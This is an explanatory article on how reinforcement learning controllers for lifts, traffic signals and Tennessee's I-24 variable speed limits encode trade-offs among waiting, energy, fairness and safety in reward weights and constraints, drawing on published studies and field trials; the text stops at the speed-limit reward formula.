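# How deployed reinforcement learning controllers trade off waiting time, energy, fairness and safety

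## How a conflict between interests becomes a reward function

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results with a number, and adjusting it to score higher over time. Researchers developed the method largely on games and simulated machines, but companies and public agencies now use RL controllers to post motorway speed limits, run cooling plants and assign ride-hailing drivers to riders.

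Systems like these serve several groups, and what helps one often harms another. In an office tower's lifts, for example, people in the lobby want a car now, people riding want fewer stops, and the building's owner pays for electricity and wear on the machinery. Each of them is a stakeholder, meaning any person or group that gains or loses by what the controller does, whether or not anyone consulted them. An RL controller trains on a single score, so somebody has to settle the conflict beforehand, in a formula, a limit or a rule. But Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that system owners often lack a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that once a controller starts to improve one measure, people discover others that also need protecting.

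### State, action, reward and policy

The *state* is the situation the controller faces at a given moment. For lifts, it includes which buttons people have pressed, how long ago they pressed them, and each car's position and direction. An *action* is one of the moves available, such as stopping at the next floor or passing it. A *reward function* is the formula that scores the results, and the *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

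Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy in the mid-1990s for a simulated building with ten storeys and four cars, during the afternoon rush to the lobby. That building has about 3 × 10²² possible states, counting only the buttons and the rough positions and directions of the cars, which is too many to list with a best action for each. They therefore used small neural networks to estimate the total penalty likely to follow each choice, "stop" or "continue". After every decision, the training algorithm compared the estimate with the penalty that built up before the car's next decision plus the network's estimate from that point on, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. The cars chose roughly at random at first and relied more on the estimates as training went on. Each controller trained on 60,000 simulated hours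 of traffic, which took four days on a workstation of the period.

Even a simple reward such as "seconds of waiting" depends on what the building can measure. A lit button on the seventh floor shows that somebody is waiting there, but not how many people have joined since. Crites and Barto's simulator recorded every arrival, and they tried calculating the reward from that full record. They also tried a reward that a real building could compute, using the time since the button press as the first passenger's wait and a statistical estimate for everyone who arrived later. The estimated version worked slightly better, which they presumed was because the networks were learning averages anyway.

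### A weight is a price

A reward function with several aims generally adds up a weighted score for each. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the sum as r(s, a) = Σ αⱼ rⱼ(s, a), where rⱼ(s, a) is the score on aim j for taking action a in state s, and αⱼ is the *weight* on that score.

Changing the weight can change which policy is preferred, even when the lifts, passengers and power supply stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a building manager has two dispatching policies. Policy A gives a mean wait of 20 seconds and uses 10 kWh an hour, while Policy B gives 28 seconds and uses 8 kWh. If the penalty is the mean wait in seconds plus a weight λ times the hourly energy use, A's penalty is 20 + 10λ and B's is 28 + 8λ. The two are equal at λ = 4 seconds per kWh. A has the lower penalty at λ = 3, by 50 to 52, and B has the lower penalty at λ = 5, by 68 to 70.

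So whoever sets λ decides how many seconds of waiting a unit of energy is worth. Converting that value into money shows how odd it can be if nobody examines it. If 300 people use the lifts each hour, B adds 40 minutes to their combined wait to save 2 kWh. With electricity at $0.20 a kWh, a manager who picks B saves 40 cents, which values the passengers' time at 60 cents an hour. In a quiet hour with 30 passengers and the same figures for A and B, the implied value is $6 an hour, because the formula includes the mean wait but not the number of people waiting.

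Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, publish the full set of weights for a more realistic case. They built a simulator of the six lifts and fifteen floors at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, using a record of button presses from June 2023. Whenever someone presses a hall button, their controller chooses which one, two or three lifts to send, from 41 possible combinations. The reward falls by 0.01 every tenth of a second for each passenger waiting or riding, and by another 0.01 for each lift in motion. Moving one lift for a second therefore lowers the reward as much as one person waiting or riding for a second. If a lift stops for a call but is too full to take anyone on, the penalty is 10, equal to 100 seconds of one person's time. The reward rises by 2 each time a passenger boards a lift and by another 2 when they leave it.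 Every passenger eventually does both, so these bonuses have little effect on the trade-off, but they give the controller feedback sooner after the action that led to it.

The two researchers balanced these numbers by hand. The penalty for movement only roughly approximates energy use, because it is a flat rate per second of movement and leaves out a trip's load and direction. *Reducing Energy Consumption by an Optimization Algorithm in Elevator Group Control* (Glad, Kokkala and colleagues, 2022) lists both, along with distance, as the main influences on the electricity a trip uses.

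With these weights, the Amsterdam controller saved about 2 seconds per passenger, or 10 per cent, compared with a rule-based dispatcher of a kind still common in ThyssenKrupp lifts, but it used more energy. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet attribute this to the balance of the rewards, which they point out can be changed just by editing the weights. The controller would then have to train again, so a manager could not change the balance immediately.

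An owner who doesn't want to set the weights of the objectives in advance can look at the possible trade-offs first, but someone still has to choose one. In *Model-Based Multiobjective Optimization of Elevator Group Control*, Vodopija, Stork and colleagues used simplified models of three lift systems in Ljubljana to search for the Pareto front between waiting time and number of stops. The front is the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Computing it directly can also reveal good compromises that a weighted sum would miss.

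### Limits and priorities

Some aims should not be traded off against others in the reward. Few passengers would accept a lift that carried them past their floor, however much time this saved others. A *hard constraint* is a limit that every action must obey, even when breaking it would increase the reward. Crites and Barto imposed two for passengers' sake: a car cannot pass a floor where someone aboard wants to get off, and it cannot reverse until it has stopped at every floor ahead that passengers inside have requested. Wan, Lee and Shin (2024), in *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*, enforce the rule about reversing by *action masking*, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses.

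A *soft constraint* penalizes a violation but leaves it possible. The Amsterdam study allows a comparison of the two methods. In one version of the controller, each of the six lifts had its own output, a separate yes or no to every call. All six outputs could be no, so Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet set a penalty of 100 for sending nothing, equal to nearly 17 minutes of one person's time. The trained controller still left some calls without any lift, because it coordinated the six outputs poorly. The version that chose among 41 combinations had no "send nothing" option, so that failure could not occur.

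A limit can also apply to a total. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the usual formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises R(π) subject to Cᵏ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k. Here R(π) is the total reward of policy π, Cᵏ(π) is the cost it accumulates on constraint k, and Vₖ is the limit on that cost. Since the cost is a sum or an average over time, a policy can stay within the limit overall and still have very high costs for an afternoon. This kind of constraint therefore suits a monthly energy budget better than a guarantee of stopping at a passenger's floor.

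Choosing a limit also implies a relative weight for energy and waiting time, though the weight is harder to see. In the invented example, the rule "use as little energy as possible while keeping the mean wait under 25 seconds" selects policy A. Raising the limit to 30 seconds selects B instead, which has the same effect as moving λ from one side of 4 to the other. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention a variant, the budgeted Markov decision process, that learns a policy for a range of limits, so that users can compare the trade-offs before choosing one.

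The remaining method is to rank the aims in a fixed order of priority. The controller satisfies the first aim, then pursues the second as far as the first allows. If waiting time ranked first and the order were applied strictly, the controller would use any amount of electricity to save a tenth of a second. A workable version sets a target for each aim, and the controller moves to the next aim once the lifts meet that target.

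Glad and colleagues come close to this with a conventional controller that uses no RL. At each decision, it looks for the assignment of calls to cars that minimises a weighted total of waiting time, riding time and energy. Two feedback loops adjust the weights through the day. One compares the mean wait with a target of 25 seconds, and the other compares the extra time rides take over a non-stop trip with a target of 20 seconds. Each loop outputs a signal between 0 and 1 that rises while its measure is above target and falls while it is below.

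When the riding signal reaches 1, the controller ignores energy and minimises the total time from button press to destination, which lets the lifts move the most people. When the riding signal is 0 and the waiting signal is 1, it minimises only waiting time. When both are 0, it minimises only energy use. The controller therefore puts capacity first, then waiting, then energy. Instead of setting λ, the owner states that a 25-second wait is good enough. The weight on energy then changes with the traffic, from zero when the lifts can barely keep up with demand to very high when the building is nearly empty.

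In simulated office buildings, this controller reduced the energy that lifts use while running by 17 per cent where passengers press ordinary up and down buttons. Where passengers key in their destination before boarding and are immediately assigned a car, it saved 9 per cent, but they waited 11 per cent longer on average and took 6 per cent longer to arrive. This trade-off between energy and passengers' time occurred mostly in off-peak hours.

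Lift manufacturers were making this trade long before anyone applied RL to it. In *知能群管理エレベーターシステムの開発* (1983), Hitachi described a commercial system that simulated the relation between waiting and power use for each traffic pattern, then chose control settings to meet a power-saving target without making waits much longer. In *個性化知能群管理エレベーターシステムの開発* (1989), the company added riding time and crowding to the objectives, with priorities that could differ between buildings and change after the lifts entered service. Toshiba's figures for its own group control, which Japan's environment ministry cites in *エレベータへの群管理運転システムの導入*, also show that energy savings depend on traffic, falling from 27 per cent in quiet periods to 15 per cent in normal ones and 5 per cent in busy ones.

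### Whose waiting counts

A weight settles how much waiting matters against energy. It leaves open whose waiting matters, and that depends on the statistic inside the waiting term. Suppose three passengers wait 5, 5 and 65 seconds under one policy and 30 seconds each under another. On the mean the first policy wins, by 25 seconds to 30. On the mean of the squares it loses badly, by 1,425 to 900, because the 65-second wait alone contributes 4,225 to the sum before the division by three. An engineer who squares the waits has decided that two people should give up 25 seconds each to spare a third person 35. One can defend that decision or attack it, but it is a decision about fairness, and it sits in an exponent. (In this example the ranking flips at an exponent of about 1.34.)

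Crites and Barto listed four candidate objectives: the mean wait, the mean of wait plus ride, the share of passengers who wait more than a threshold such as 60 seconds, and the sum of squared waits. They chose the sum of squared waits because it tends to keep waits short "while also encouraging fair service". Their results show how much the ranking of controllers depends on the measure used to compare them.

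| Simulated traffic | Controller | Mean wait (s) | Mean squared wait | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down only | Sector-based | 21.4 | 674 | 1.12% |
| Down only | Load balancing | 19.4 | 658 | 2.74% |
| Down only | RL, one network per car | 14.7 | 313 | 0.07% |
| Down, some up | Look-ahead search | 17.9 | 476 | 0.50% |
| Down, some up | RL, one network per car | 16.9 | 468 | 1.40% |

The sector-based controller resembles those used in many real lifts at the time. Load balancing has a shorter mean wait, so a manager who compared only mean waits would switch to it, and more than twice as many passengers would then wait over a minute. The RL controller beats both on every measure when all the traffic runs down to the lobby. When some passengers travel up, it still has the shortest mean wait, but its share of waits over a minute is nearly three times that of the look-ahead search.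 However, the RL controller had trained only on down traffic, and the search needed so much computing that it would have been hard to run in a real building.

The effect of an exponent also depends on whether it applies to the running penalty or to the completed wait. Wan and colleagues penalise their controller continuously while a passenger waits, at a rate equal to the time waited so far raised to the power 0, 1 or 2. They add a similar penalty for riding and a constant to balance the two. Without discounting, a complete wait of W seconds adds a total penalty of W, W²/2 or W³/3, so a running penalty proportional to the time waited so far penalises squared waits. Crites and Barto give the sum of squared waits as an example of the running penalty itself, which adds up to a cubic penalty, harsher on long waits than the objective they name.

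Vodopija and colleagues likewise argue that discomfort grows faster than the time spent waiting. They raise their objectives to a power between 1 and 2 and concede that the choice of power "is subjective". But they apply the power after averaging over the whole system. This penalizes a high average more heavily but does not account for how waits differ between passengers. Waits of 5, 5 and 65 seconds get the same penalty as three waits of 25, whatever the power, because their averages are equal. The Amsterdam reward has no exponent. Apart from discounting, a passenger's sixtieth second of waiting adds the same penalty as the first, so the reward is higher for waits of 5, 5 and 65 seconds than for three waits of 30.

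Because a single score can hide all of this, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend that developers report each component of the reward separately, so stakeholders can see the trade-offs and choose among them. They also recommend reporting results for separate groups of users and for the worst cases, alongside the average. For lifts, that could mean a table of waiting times by floor, since the building's average can be good even if people on one floor always have a long wait.

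### From simulated lifts to deployed controllers

All of these RL results for lifts come from simulation, from Crites and Barto's work, including their longer journal account, *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (1998), to that of Wan and colleagues in 2024 and the Amsterdam study a year later. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet leave testing in a working building for the future, and they note that their controller would need a rule-based companion for situations such as a fire or a lift out of service. None of these studies describes a learned dispatcher running in an occupied building, though some manufacturer may have one and not have published anything about it.

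A controller counts as deployed once its policy's output has reached real equipment or real users. A controller tested only in a simulated building does not count, however closely the simulation copies a real building, and neither does one that runs alongside the working controller without anyone acting on its output. By this definition, RL lift control is well studied, but the published evidence does not show that it has been deployed.

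For a controller that does pass the test, the first question is who chose the weights, limits or priorities in its objective, and whether the people disadvantaged by those choices had any part in them. A university's estates office and its students might well disagree about whether the objective should penalise moving a lift as heavily as keeping a person waiting. The second question is who could overrule the controller. An *override* is an intervention by a person or a fixed rule that replaces the learned controller's decision. It can come from an operator at a console or from code that checks each output before the equipment responds. The third question is what failed. Calls that got no lift in the Amsterdam simulator only lowered the reward, but in a building they would have left people standing in a corridor, and an average over the whole day might not have shown it.

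The last consideration is the strength of the evidence. A manufacturer's figure given without an account of the comparison behind it, such as Toshiba's 27 per cent, is weaker evidence than a trial that alternates the old and new controllers on the same equipment under similar demand. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the people who measured the result built the controller, and whether they reported results for every group or only for the one that improved.

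## Traffic signals: drivers, pedestrians and side streets

Traffic signals divide green time among people who cannot all move at once. Drivers on the main road want the green to continue, drivers on the side streets want it to change, and pedestrians often need every vehicle to stop. Researchers have tried RL on this problem in simulation for more than two decades. Unlike the lift controllers, some of these policies have since run real junctions.

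### What the policy observes and chooses

Traffic engineers group the green lights at a junction into *stages*. Lights in the same stage can be green together because the movements they allow do not conflict. Controlling the junction means deciding which stage comes next and how long it lasts.

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) models a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester where Vivacity Labs (now VivaCity) had installed camera sensors. The policy observes which stage is running and whether vehicles occupy each monitored stretch of lane, at 0.6-second intervals over the previous 12 seconds. A second study of the same junction adds the pedestrian push-button, and the policy can then choose green for the main road, the side roads, or all four pedestrian crossings with every vehicle stopped. Once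 a stage has run for its minimum time, the policy chooses again every 0.6 seconds and can extend the current stage without limit.

This freedom matters if the reward is the negative of total vehicle delay. Suppose a car arrives on the main road every three seconds during rush hour, and the road needs all its green time to clear them. Letting one car out of a side street stops the main road for 15 seconds, including the changeovers. Five cars join the main-road queue in that time, and because the road has no spare capacity, the queue stays five cars longer until the rush ends. Keeping the side street on red delays only one car, so total delay is lowest if that driver waits for the whole rush hour.

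In quieter traffic, the five cars soon clear after waiting a total of about 38 seconds, and a controller that added up delay over several minutes would let the lone car go. But discounting later rewards can reverse that choice. In the Manchester studies, a reward counts for 0.8 times as much as one received a decision earlier, and a policy that keeps extending the green makes a decision every 0.6 seconds. If the penalty is the waiting time since the last decision, the total discounted penalty for one car waiting forever is only 3 seconds, or 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8). Changing the stage counts as a single decision, so the main road's 38 seconds are counted in one penalty, which outweighs the lone car's 3 seconds.

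A pedestrian is in the same position as the lone car. Even a crowd of 20 can count the same as one person, because the push-button shows that somebody is waiting but not how many.

### Thirty rewards at one junction

In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) tested how much the choice of reward changes outcomes for drivers and pedestrians. They simulated a real junction and calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of data from the junction's sensors.

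The study compared 30 reward functions from five families: queue length, waiting time, delay (time lost by travelling below the speed limit), average speed, and throughput (the number of people and vehicles that get across). Each reward has the form R = aRᵛ + bRᵖ, where Rᵛ is the score for vehicles, Rᵖ the score for pedestrians, and a and b are weights that add up to 1. For waiting time, delay and throughput, the study tested pedestrian weights of 50, 80 and 95 per cent.

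For each reward they trained ten copies of the policy, kept the best one, and tested it in 100 half-hour runs at each of three traffic levels. They also ran two conventional controllers. System D, common in the UK, extends a green whenever it detects another vehicle, and the other always serves the longest queue. The table gives mean waits in seconds for some of these controllers. Peak traffic is 2,117 vehicles an hour, roughly where the junction saturates under conventional control, and the heaviest level is about 2,400.

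| Reward or controller | Vehicles, peak | Pedestrians, peak | Vehicles, heaviest | Pedestrians, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 10.9 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 10.7 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 14.7 | 110.3 | 28.8 | 228.5 |
| Waiting time, 95% pedestrian weight | 16.5 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 20.1 |
| Delay, equal weights | 8.6 | 849.5 | 14.4 | 849.5 |
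| Delay, 95% pedestrian weight | 11.4 | 30.3 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| Throughput, equal weights | 35.3 | 26.3 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| System D | 18.7 | 51.6 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Longest queue first | 10.0 | 397.2 | 21.6 | 596.3 |

Average speed did best overall, with queue length close behind. At peak demand, the speed reward in the table cut the mean wait by 42 per cent for vehicles and 70 per cent for pedestrians, compared with System D. Its advantage over queue length was much smaller: pedestrians waited about 2 seconds less and drivers slightly longer. (Another speed reward is missing from the table because its printed results for the heaviest traffic duplicate System D's results for normal traffic, apparently by mistake.)

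Some of the gap to System D comes from the choice of baseline. System D adds 1.5 seconds of green for any vehicle, so busy traffic makes it hard for the system to reach the pedestrian stage. The study did not include MOVA, the main British system for isolated junctions, or SCOOT, which coordinates groups of them.

Of the 30 rewards, the delay reward with equal weights gave drivers the shortest waits at peak demand, but pedestrians waited more than 14 minutes on average. The pedestrian average was identical at all three traffic levels. If pedestrians arrived steadily through a half-hour run and never got a green, their mean wait would be about 15 minutes, so this policy had probably stopped serving them.

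Raising the pedestrian weight to 95 per cent reduced that wait to 30 seconds, but a larger weight doesn't always help the group it favours. Under the throughput reward in normal traffic, pedestrians waited 24 seconds with equal weights and 101 seconds when they had 95 per cent of the weight. Changing the weights produces the intended trade-off only if training finds a good policy for the new reward, which evidently didn't happen here.

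Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton recommend the speed rewards partly because nobody has to tune these weights. The vehicle part is the average speed as a fraction of the maximum. In one version, the pedestrian part is the total pedestrian wait divided by a desirable maximum, τₘₐₓ, and capped at 1. Both parts therefore run from 0 to 1. But τₘₐₓ does much the same job as a weight, since halving it doubles the effect of each second a pedestrian waits, up to the cap. (The printed formula adds the pedestrian part, which would reward long waits. The short waits in the results suggest that the software subtracted it.)

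They suggest that speed and queue length work well because both measure the junction at a single moment, whereas accumulated waiting or delay also depends on how long the last action took. Measuring only a single moment could hurt a driver on a side street, however. If 20 cars are passing at the speed limit while one stands at a red light, the average speed is 95 per cent of the limit, whether that car has waited ten seconds or ten minutes. The study averages vehicle waits over all approaches, so its results cannot show whether the side streets did badly.

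The vehicles-only study gives a rough idea of how much longer drivers wait when pedestrians get their own stage. At the same peak demand, its best reward, also based on speed and adjusted for demand, produced a mean vehicle wait of 8.2 seconds, compared with 10.9 seconds when pedestrians were included.

### Penalising the longest wait

Instead of squaring each wait, as some lift controllers do, a designer can put the longest wait into the reward directly. Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoR*, did this in a simulation of a 750-metre road through an American university campus, with one junction and several signalled crossings. They started from an existing measure, the Maximum Wait Aggregated Queue:

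MWAQ = (longest individual wait) × (total number queuing)

MWAQ multiplies the longest wait by the number of cars queuing, and a lower score is better. Suppose one driver has waited 60 seconds on a side street and nine cars have just stopped on the main road. The score is 60 × 10 = 600. Serving the side street might leave 14 cars queuing on the main road, none for more than 20 seconds, which would lower the score to at most 20 × 14 = 280. A reward based only on queue length would rate this as worse, because the queue grew from 10 cars to 14. With MWAQ, the policy gains more by ending a long wait the longer it lasts.

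Poudel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for vehicles and pedestrians, at the junction and at the crossings, and multiply each by its own weight. That gives four terms, Q₁ to Q₄, after they combine the crossings. They then compared three rewards: the basic measure, a version with a linearly increasing penalty, and an exponential version,

R = −(e^(βQ₁) + e^(βQ₂) + e^(βQ₃) + e^(βQ₄)),

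where β sets how steeply the penalty rises. When βQ goes from 1 to 2, the penalty grows by 4.7, and when it goes from 3 to 4, it grows by 34.5. The policy therefore gains most by helping whichever group is worst off. The crossings stayed in the same places for this comparison, which gave the following changes from the basic measure.

| Version | Total wait, vehicles | Total wait, pedestrians | Longest wait, vehicles | Longest wait, pedestrians |
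|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −50.3% | −5.9% | −21.6% | negligible (1.0%) |
| Exponential | −54.6% | −15.1% | −31.8% | −17.8% |

The exponential version protected the person who waited longest and also reduced total waits. But all three rewards include the longest wait, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do against an ordinary reward for average waits. A score based on the longest wait also leaves out all the others. If one person has waited 60 seconds, the score is the same whether the next-longest wait is 5 seconds or 59.

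The full system also chose where to put the crossings. With its layout, the mean wait was 1.3 seconds for pedestrians and 9.9 seconds for vehicles, compared with 6.0 and 28.4 seconds under a fixed timetable. A fixed timetable is easier to beat than a system that responds to traffic. The campus has 11 pedestrians for every vehicle, and the simulation gave the policy noise-free observations and left out people who cross on red.

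### What the junction hardware fixes

An RL policy controls the lamps indirectly. In the Manchester model, it requests a stage from a conventional signal controller, which carries out the request within its own limits. The controller enforces a minimum green and an *intergreen*, the clearance time between one stage's green and the next, and allows only certain sequences of stages. Before the main-road green, for instance, it must run a short stage for right-turning traffic, so the policy has to request the change before the traffic at the start of that green can be observed. Conflicting greens cannot occur together because no stage contains both.

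These are hard constraints, and the signal controller works as a *safety guard*, meaning fixed code that checks or changes the policy's output before it reaches the equipment. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left accident avoidance and the frequency of signal changes out of their rewards because signal controllers already handle both. In the campus simulation, each choice similarly lasts ten time steps, and every change includes a yellow light and then an all-red period.

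People still have to choose the lengths of the yellow and red clearance intervals. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deploying RL signals on real streets, notes that the US federal manual leaves these lengths to "engineering judgement", though states may add requirements.

None of the limits in the Manchester model prevents an endless red. The policy that left pedestrians waiting for 14 minutes could do so while obeying every minimum green and clearance time. Preventing this would take another hard constraint, such as a maximum time between pressing the button and getting a green. Long reds can also be unsafe, and Chen and colleagues describe one RL design that penalises them because frustrated drivers take risks.

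Emergency vehicles usually bypass the trade-off. Under *preemption*, which agencies use for fire engines and trains, a predefined routine replaces the normal signal plan, and the junction may need several cycles to recover. Under *priority*, the weaker arrangement usually used for buses, the vehicle sends a request and the controller may or may not change the lights. Preemption overrides normal control, but an RL designer could handle bus priority in the reward by giving a late bus more weight than a car. Agencies still have to decide who comes first under either arrangement, and American agencies disagree, for example, about whether a train's preemption should take precedence over pedestrians.

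### Live junctions

VivaCity started running RL traffic signals in 2020, although Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed any. Traffic Technology Today (2020) reported that the company's system went live early that year and was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity described a single policy, trained in simulation, that coordinated five junctions on the Manchester–Salford border.

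VivaCity ran the policy from 7am to 7pm at the Manchester junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, in an A/B test that compared periods under one controller with periods under another. Early results showed 30 per cent shorter journey times on key routes. A later company article in Future Transport News, *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, gives an average reduction of 23 per cent. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government programme, attributes that figure to a single Salford junction in 2021, at the end of four years of trials covering 15 junctions. Avtan (2026), in *Smart Transportation and Signalisation in Manchester*, reports an average of 55 seconds per trip over 103,525 trips before VivaCity's pilot began. If the 23 per cent reduction and the 55-second average describe the same junction, the saving was about 13 seconds a trip.

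VivaCity's next trial, in Cambridge, had a tougher baseline. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021) sets out a 12-month test at a junction under MOVA control and in a busier area under SCOOT, with plans to measure waits for pedestrians and cyclists, journey times for buses, and general traffic. VivaCity lists four junctions and reports that the new controller shortened journeys there by only 1 per cent. It also reports that pedestrians waited 30 per cent less when the controller gave them priority. VivaCity's chief executive described journey times for motor traffic as similar to those under "a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system".

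The gain for drivers fell from 42 per cent in the Warwick simulation to 23 per cent in Salford and 1 per cent in Cambridge. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulation measured waiting and the trials measured whole journeys, which include time spent moving. But the baselines probably explain much of the difference. VivaCity itself says that SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30 per cent over time and that recalibrating it by hand is expensive. A new controller can look very good next to one that hasn't been recalibrated, and recalibrating the old system might bring some of the same benefit. That comparison is still the relevant one for a city that can't afford to recalibrate regularly.

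Almost all of these numbers come from the seller or its partners. VivaCity says outsiders evaluated the Cambridge system against MOVA, but the main findings it lists from that evaluation are about sensor accuracy, not waiting times.

An A/B test requires a way to hand the junction back to its old controller, and a policy that works from 7am to 7pm needs something else to run the lights overnight. VivaCity's articles describe alerts that replaced constant human monitoring and at first went to the company's own staff. The articles do not explain who at the transport authority could restore the old plan, how long it would take, or whether a sensor failure would trigger the switch automatically. Chen and colleagues describe the usual structure of signal systems as three levels, with a traffic management centre setting policy, a master controller coordinating a group of junctions, and a local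 controller at each junction. An engineer at the centre could in principle order the local controller to ignore the learned policy's requests and follow a stored plan.

More recent field reports cover larger deployments, but they do not establish that the controllers use RL. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) covers AI signals at 19 junctions in the city's Haidian district. At 13 of them, average speed rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. The article contrasts the system with timings that stay the same all day. The same newspaper's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes 62 junctions in Chaoyang district, where delay at the main ones fell by at least 15 per cent on average. On Chaoyang Road, a driver making the full round trip outside peak hours now stops seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. Neither article gives waiting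 times for pedestrians or for drivers on the side streets, who are the most likely to wait longer when signals favour the main road.

The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30 per cent less time in traffic at one busy junction and a cost to the city of 30 cents an hour. It describes the system only as AI-based.

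### Which obstacles remain

The 2022 review identified four obstacles to deployment: unreliable detection, unreliable communications, the difficulty of checking what a policy will do, and the variety of people who use a road. The British trials made the most progress on the first two. According to VivaCity, the Cambridge evaluation found its cameras as accurate, day and night, as the wire loops buried in the road for conventional systems. The company also says the system can now connect by either 4G or cable.

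A signal controller can guarantee clearance times, but it cannot show an engineer why an RL policy keeps a side street on red, or how the policy will behave in unfamiliar traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) still lists simplified signal timings and too little testing under changing demand among the reasons RL is not ready for use on real roads. Its controller reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent in simulation compared with an optimised conventional one. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a simulated corridor of seven junctions with traffic 5 per cent above and 10 per cent below the measured level, a narrow range for a road that might have to take traffic from a closed motorway.

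Research has also largely overlooked road users other than car drivers. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 160 papers on RL signals in which three accounted for vehicles other than private cars and one for pedestrians. VivaCity planned to keep vehicle delay as its main performance measure and add the time pedestrians and cyclists spend stopped as a second.

Cost also matters to the authorities that would buy these systems, though it was not one of the review's four obstacles. An official at Transport for Greater Manchester told Avtan that equipping the Trinity Way junction cost about £60,000, including 11 sensors, and that each sensor costs another £500 a year to maintain. Avtan calculates that the benefits over ten years would be more than thirteen times the costs. The official was more cautious, saying that funders may see the technology as experimental and that the authority lacks suitable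 measures to justify the investment and its upkeep.

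## Motorway speed limits near Nashville: safety, speed and driver trust

Since 8 March 2024, an RL policy has set the speed limit on one of the busiest roads in Tennessee. Its designers have published the reward, the rules that can change the policy's output, and how often each rule did so. The articles about VivaCity's signals contain far less detail.

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day between Nashville and Murfreesboro. Stop-and-go traffic forms every weekday morning, and a driver doing 70 mph can come upon the back of a queue with little warning. In June 2023 the state switched on electronic signs on 67 gantries, about one every half mile in each direction over 17 miles, so it could lower the speed limit before drivers reached the queue. Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023) lists these limits as regulatory, so they are legally binding.

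A lower limit helps drivers who are about to reach a queue, but it delays everyone who slows down. Drivers who keep seeing a 40 mph limit on an open road may also stop trusting the signs.

In March 2024, a reinforcement learning policy replaced the rule-based program that ran the motorway's speed limit signs. The policy made 34 million decisions in its first six months. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* as the first system of its kind on a real road. Most of them work at Vanderbilt University, which led the policy's development.

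### One policy on 67 gantries

Each gantry has its own controller, but all the controllers run copies of the same policy. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives the traffic's speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles are in front of the sensor) near its own gantry and near the next one upstream. It also receives the limit just chosen by the next controller downstream. It then picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controller furthest downstream chooses first, and the others follow in order upstream.

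Construction delays left the team without working roadside sensors, so they trained the policy in simulation. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) describes eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch, with an hour of heavy traffic followed by an hour with half as much. The team assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs. Training took 12.5 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. They then tested the policy, without retraining it, on a simulated copy of the full westbound road with 34 gantries.

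The table compares the policy with the rule-based program in three tests. Speed variation measures how sharply traffic slows between neighbouring sensors. The values in both queue columns are multiples of the longest queue with no speed control.

| Drivers obeying | Speed variation, rules | Speed variation, RL | Longest queue, rules | Longest queue, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −60% | −58% | 1.5× | 1.3× |
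| 50% | −63% | −63% | 5.8× | 2.4× |
| 100% | −66% | −63% | 7.4× | 4.1× |

Both controllers smoothed the approach to a queue about equally well, and both made the queue longer. The longer queue was almost inevitable in the simulation, which left out ways lower limits might improve traffic flow, such as preventing crashes that block lanes.

The abstract of *MARVEL* reports that the policy improved traffic flow by 58.6 per cent compared with the rules. That matches the difference in queue length when half of drivers obeyed. At the 5 per cent that the researchers expected on I-24, the queue was only 14 per cent shorter. (The 5 per cent test also had heavier traffic and a second bottleneck.)

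*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared sensor readings from ten simulated runs with readings from ten real rush hours. The simulated readings differed from the real ones more than the real days differed from one another. The researchers consider the policy robust to this gap because fixed rules seldom had to correct its choices. But those rules only check whether a speed limit is permissible, so the low number of corrections doesn't show that the policy chose the best limits for the traffic.

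The state's final report, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), describes the system as "now learning from real-world scenarios". The Vanderbilt papers describe only a policy trained in a simulator, followed by revisions to the software around it.

### What the reward pays for

The reward for each controller has three terms:

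r = 0.2A + 0.3S + 0.5M

A stands for adaptability, S for safety and M for mobility.

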